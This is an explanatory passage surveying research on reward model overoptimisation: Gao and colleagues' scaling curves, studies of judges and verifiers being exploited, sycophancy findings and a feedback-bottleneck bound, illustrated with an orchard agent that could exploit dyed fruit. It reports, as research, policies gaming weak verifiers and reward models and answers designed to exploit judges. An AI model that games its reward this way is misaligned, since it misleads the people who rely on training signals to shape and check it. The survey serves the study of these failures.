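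Reward models are therefore the clearest case of a goal with adjustable capacity. However, when reinforcement learning trains a policy on a reward model's score, the score is a training signal, and the policy might learn some other goal. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the policy writes n answers and the system picks the one with the highest score, so the reward model is the objective the system uses to choose.

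In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled comparisons between answers, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the policies' gold scores.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

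- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues interpret α as the effect of ordinary noise in the proxy, which wastes some of the optimisation. They attribute β mostly to failures on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it might keep rewarding extra length after this had stopped helping. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

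In the reinforcement-learning experiments, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3. A fairly small improvement in the proxy goal therefore allows much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

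More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data.

Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters gave it better answers at the start and smaller gains from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that larger policies always exploit a reward model more, but it comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

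### Larger judges and larger language models

Later studies support part of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they moved beyond their training data, as expected from the work on shortcuts.

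In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing. They trained policies on the judges' preferences and evaluated the policies' stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. Increasing the size of the training judge substantially improved the results, even when that judge was already larger than the policy.

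A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it worked as a goal. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than ones that answered directly, but policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, and the 32-billion-parameter evaluator was itself a direct judge, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. A small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

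Size also doesn't reliably predict how well reward models from different families resist exploits. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the judge. The models preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter one on most types of exploit.

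*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak verifier that checked the answers against a list of criteria. All three reached similar training rewards. A stronger panel of judges gave the larger models higher scores, but these models still exploited the verifier. Among the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for every model size.

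*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked their rewards less, but that the design of the reward also mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model still had a "worse rate" of 54.9% with a reward based only on outcomes, compared with 26.4% with a reward that took the answer into account.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collects findings of this kind and reports that whether scaling helps or hurts depends on the risk and often on the method. For reward hacking, more capable agents often do worse, larger reward models do better, and policy size makes little difference. Canale proposes measuring the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as a model's size N grows, and modelling that effort as aN^α. (This α is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' curves.) If α is above 1, the effort grows faster than the model.

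In a pilot with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. An α of 0.48 means that a model ten times as large takes about three times as much effort to correct. The estimate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. The pilot did not measure reward hacking.

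### When human feedback is the bottleneck

A designer's limits can restrict how good a goal gets, whatever the agent's capacity. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as a two-stage channel. A person first forms a judgment that reflects only part of what they want, and then expresses only part of that judgment. The narrower stage limits how much information gets through.

Suppose the person wants one of M equally likely things, and the learner loses 1 point if it picks the wrong one and nothing if it picks the right one. If at most C bits get through, the expected loss is at least

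1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the minimum error rate is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, so even a perfect learner is wrong at least half the time. With about a million possibilities and the same feedback, the minimum rises to 0.75. Cao's general version also allows for partial losses and for information that everyone can observe.

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit. That is correct if each label concerns a different hidden target, because other people's answers to other questions don't reveal what a given person wants now. But information can accumulate if many labels concern one lasting preference. Three independent labels of 4 bits each could carry 12 bits, so the bound would no longer rule out a perfect choice among 1,024 possibilities.

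Where the limit applies, a more capable agent can't recover the missing information from the feedback. Cao suggests that further optimisation then tends to fit patterns in how people give feedback, and that this is consistent with sycophancy and reward hacking. The orchard agent might learn which fruit its supervisor tends to approve of, even when the supervisor is wrong.

### Better goals or better exploitation?

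A more capable agent may also understand its designers better. Larger reward models usually make better goals. Similarly, an agent that can combine smell with firmness no longer has to rely on colour. Greater capability can therefore improve the agent's goal as well as its ability to exploit flaws in that goal.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a way to compare the two effects. For reinforcement learning, a policy at distance d has not yet passed its peak if

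β ≤ α / (1 + ln d).

If α is 1, a policy that moves a distance of 10 needs a reward model with β no higher than 0.30, and one that moves a distance of 100 needs β no higher than 0.18. A tenfold increase in distance therefore requires β, the goal's error term, to fall by only about 40%. That is encouraging, but it assumes that the curve holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it and that no rare exploit like the red dye becomes reachable.

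The outcome also depends on whether the new capacity can change the goal. Giving a trained agent more planning time or better tools may leave its goal unchanged, but training a larger network can replace the proxy under the same conditions in which added capacity removes a shortcut.

Better understanding doesn't help if the reward signal is wrong. An orchard agent that has learned to maximise the colour sensor's reward may be able to tell dyed fruit from ripe fruit and still use the dye. If the signal correctly rewards ripe fruit and training includes enough dyed fruit, the same ability lets the agent avoid the dye and get more reward.
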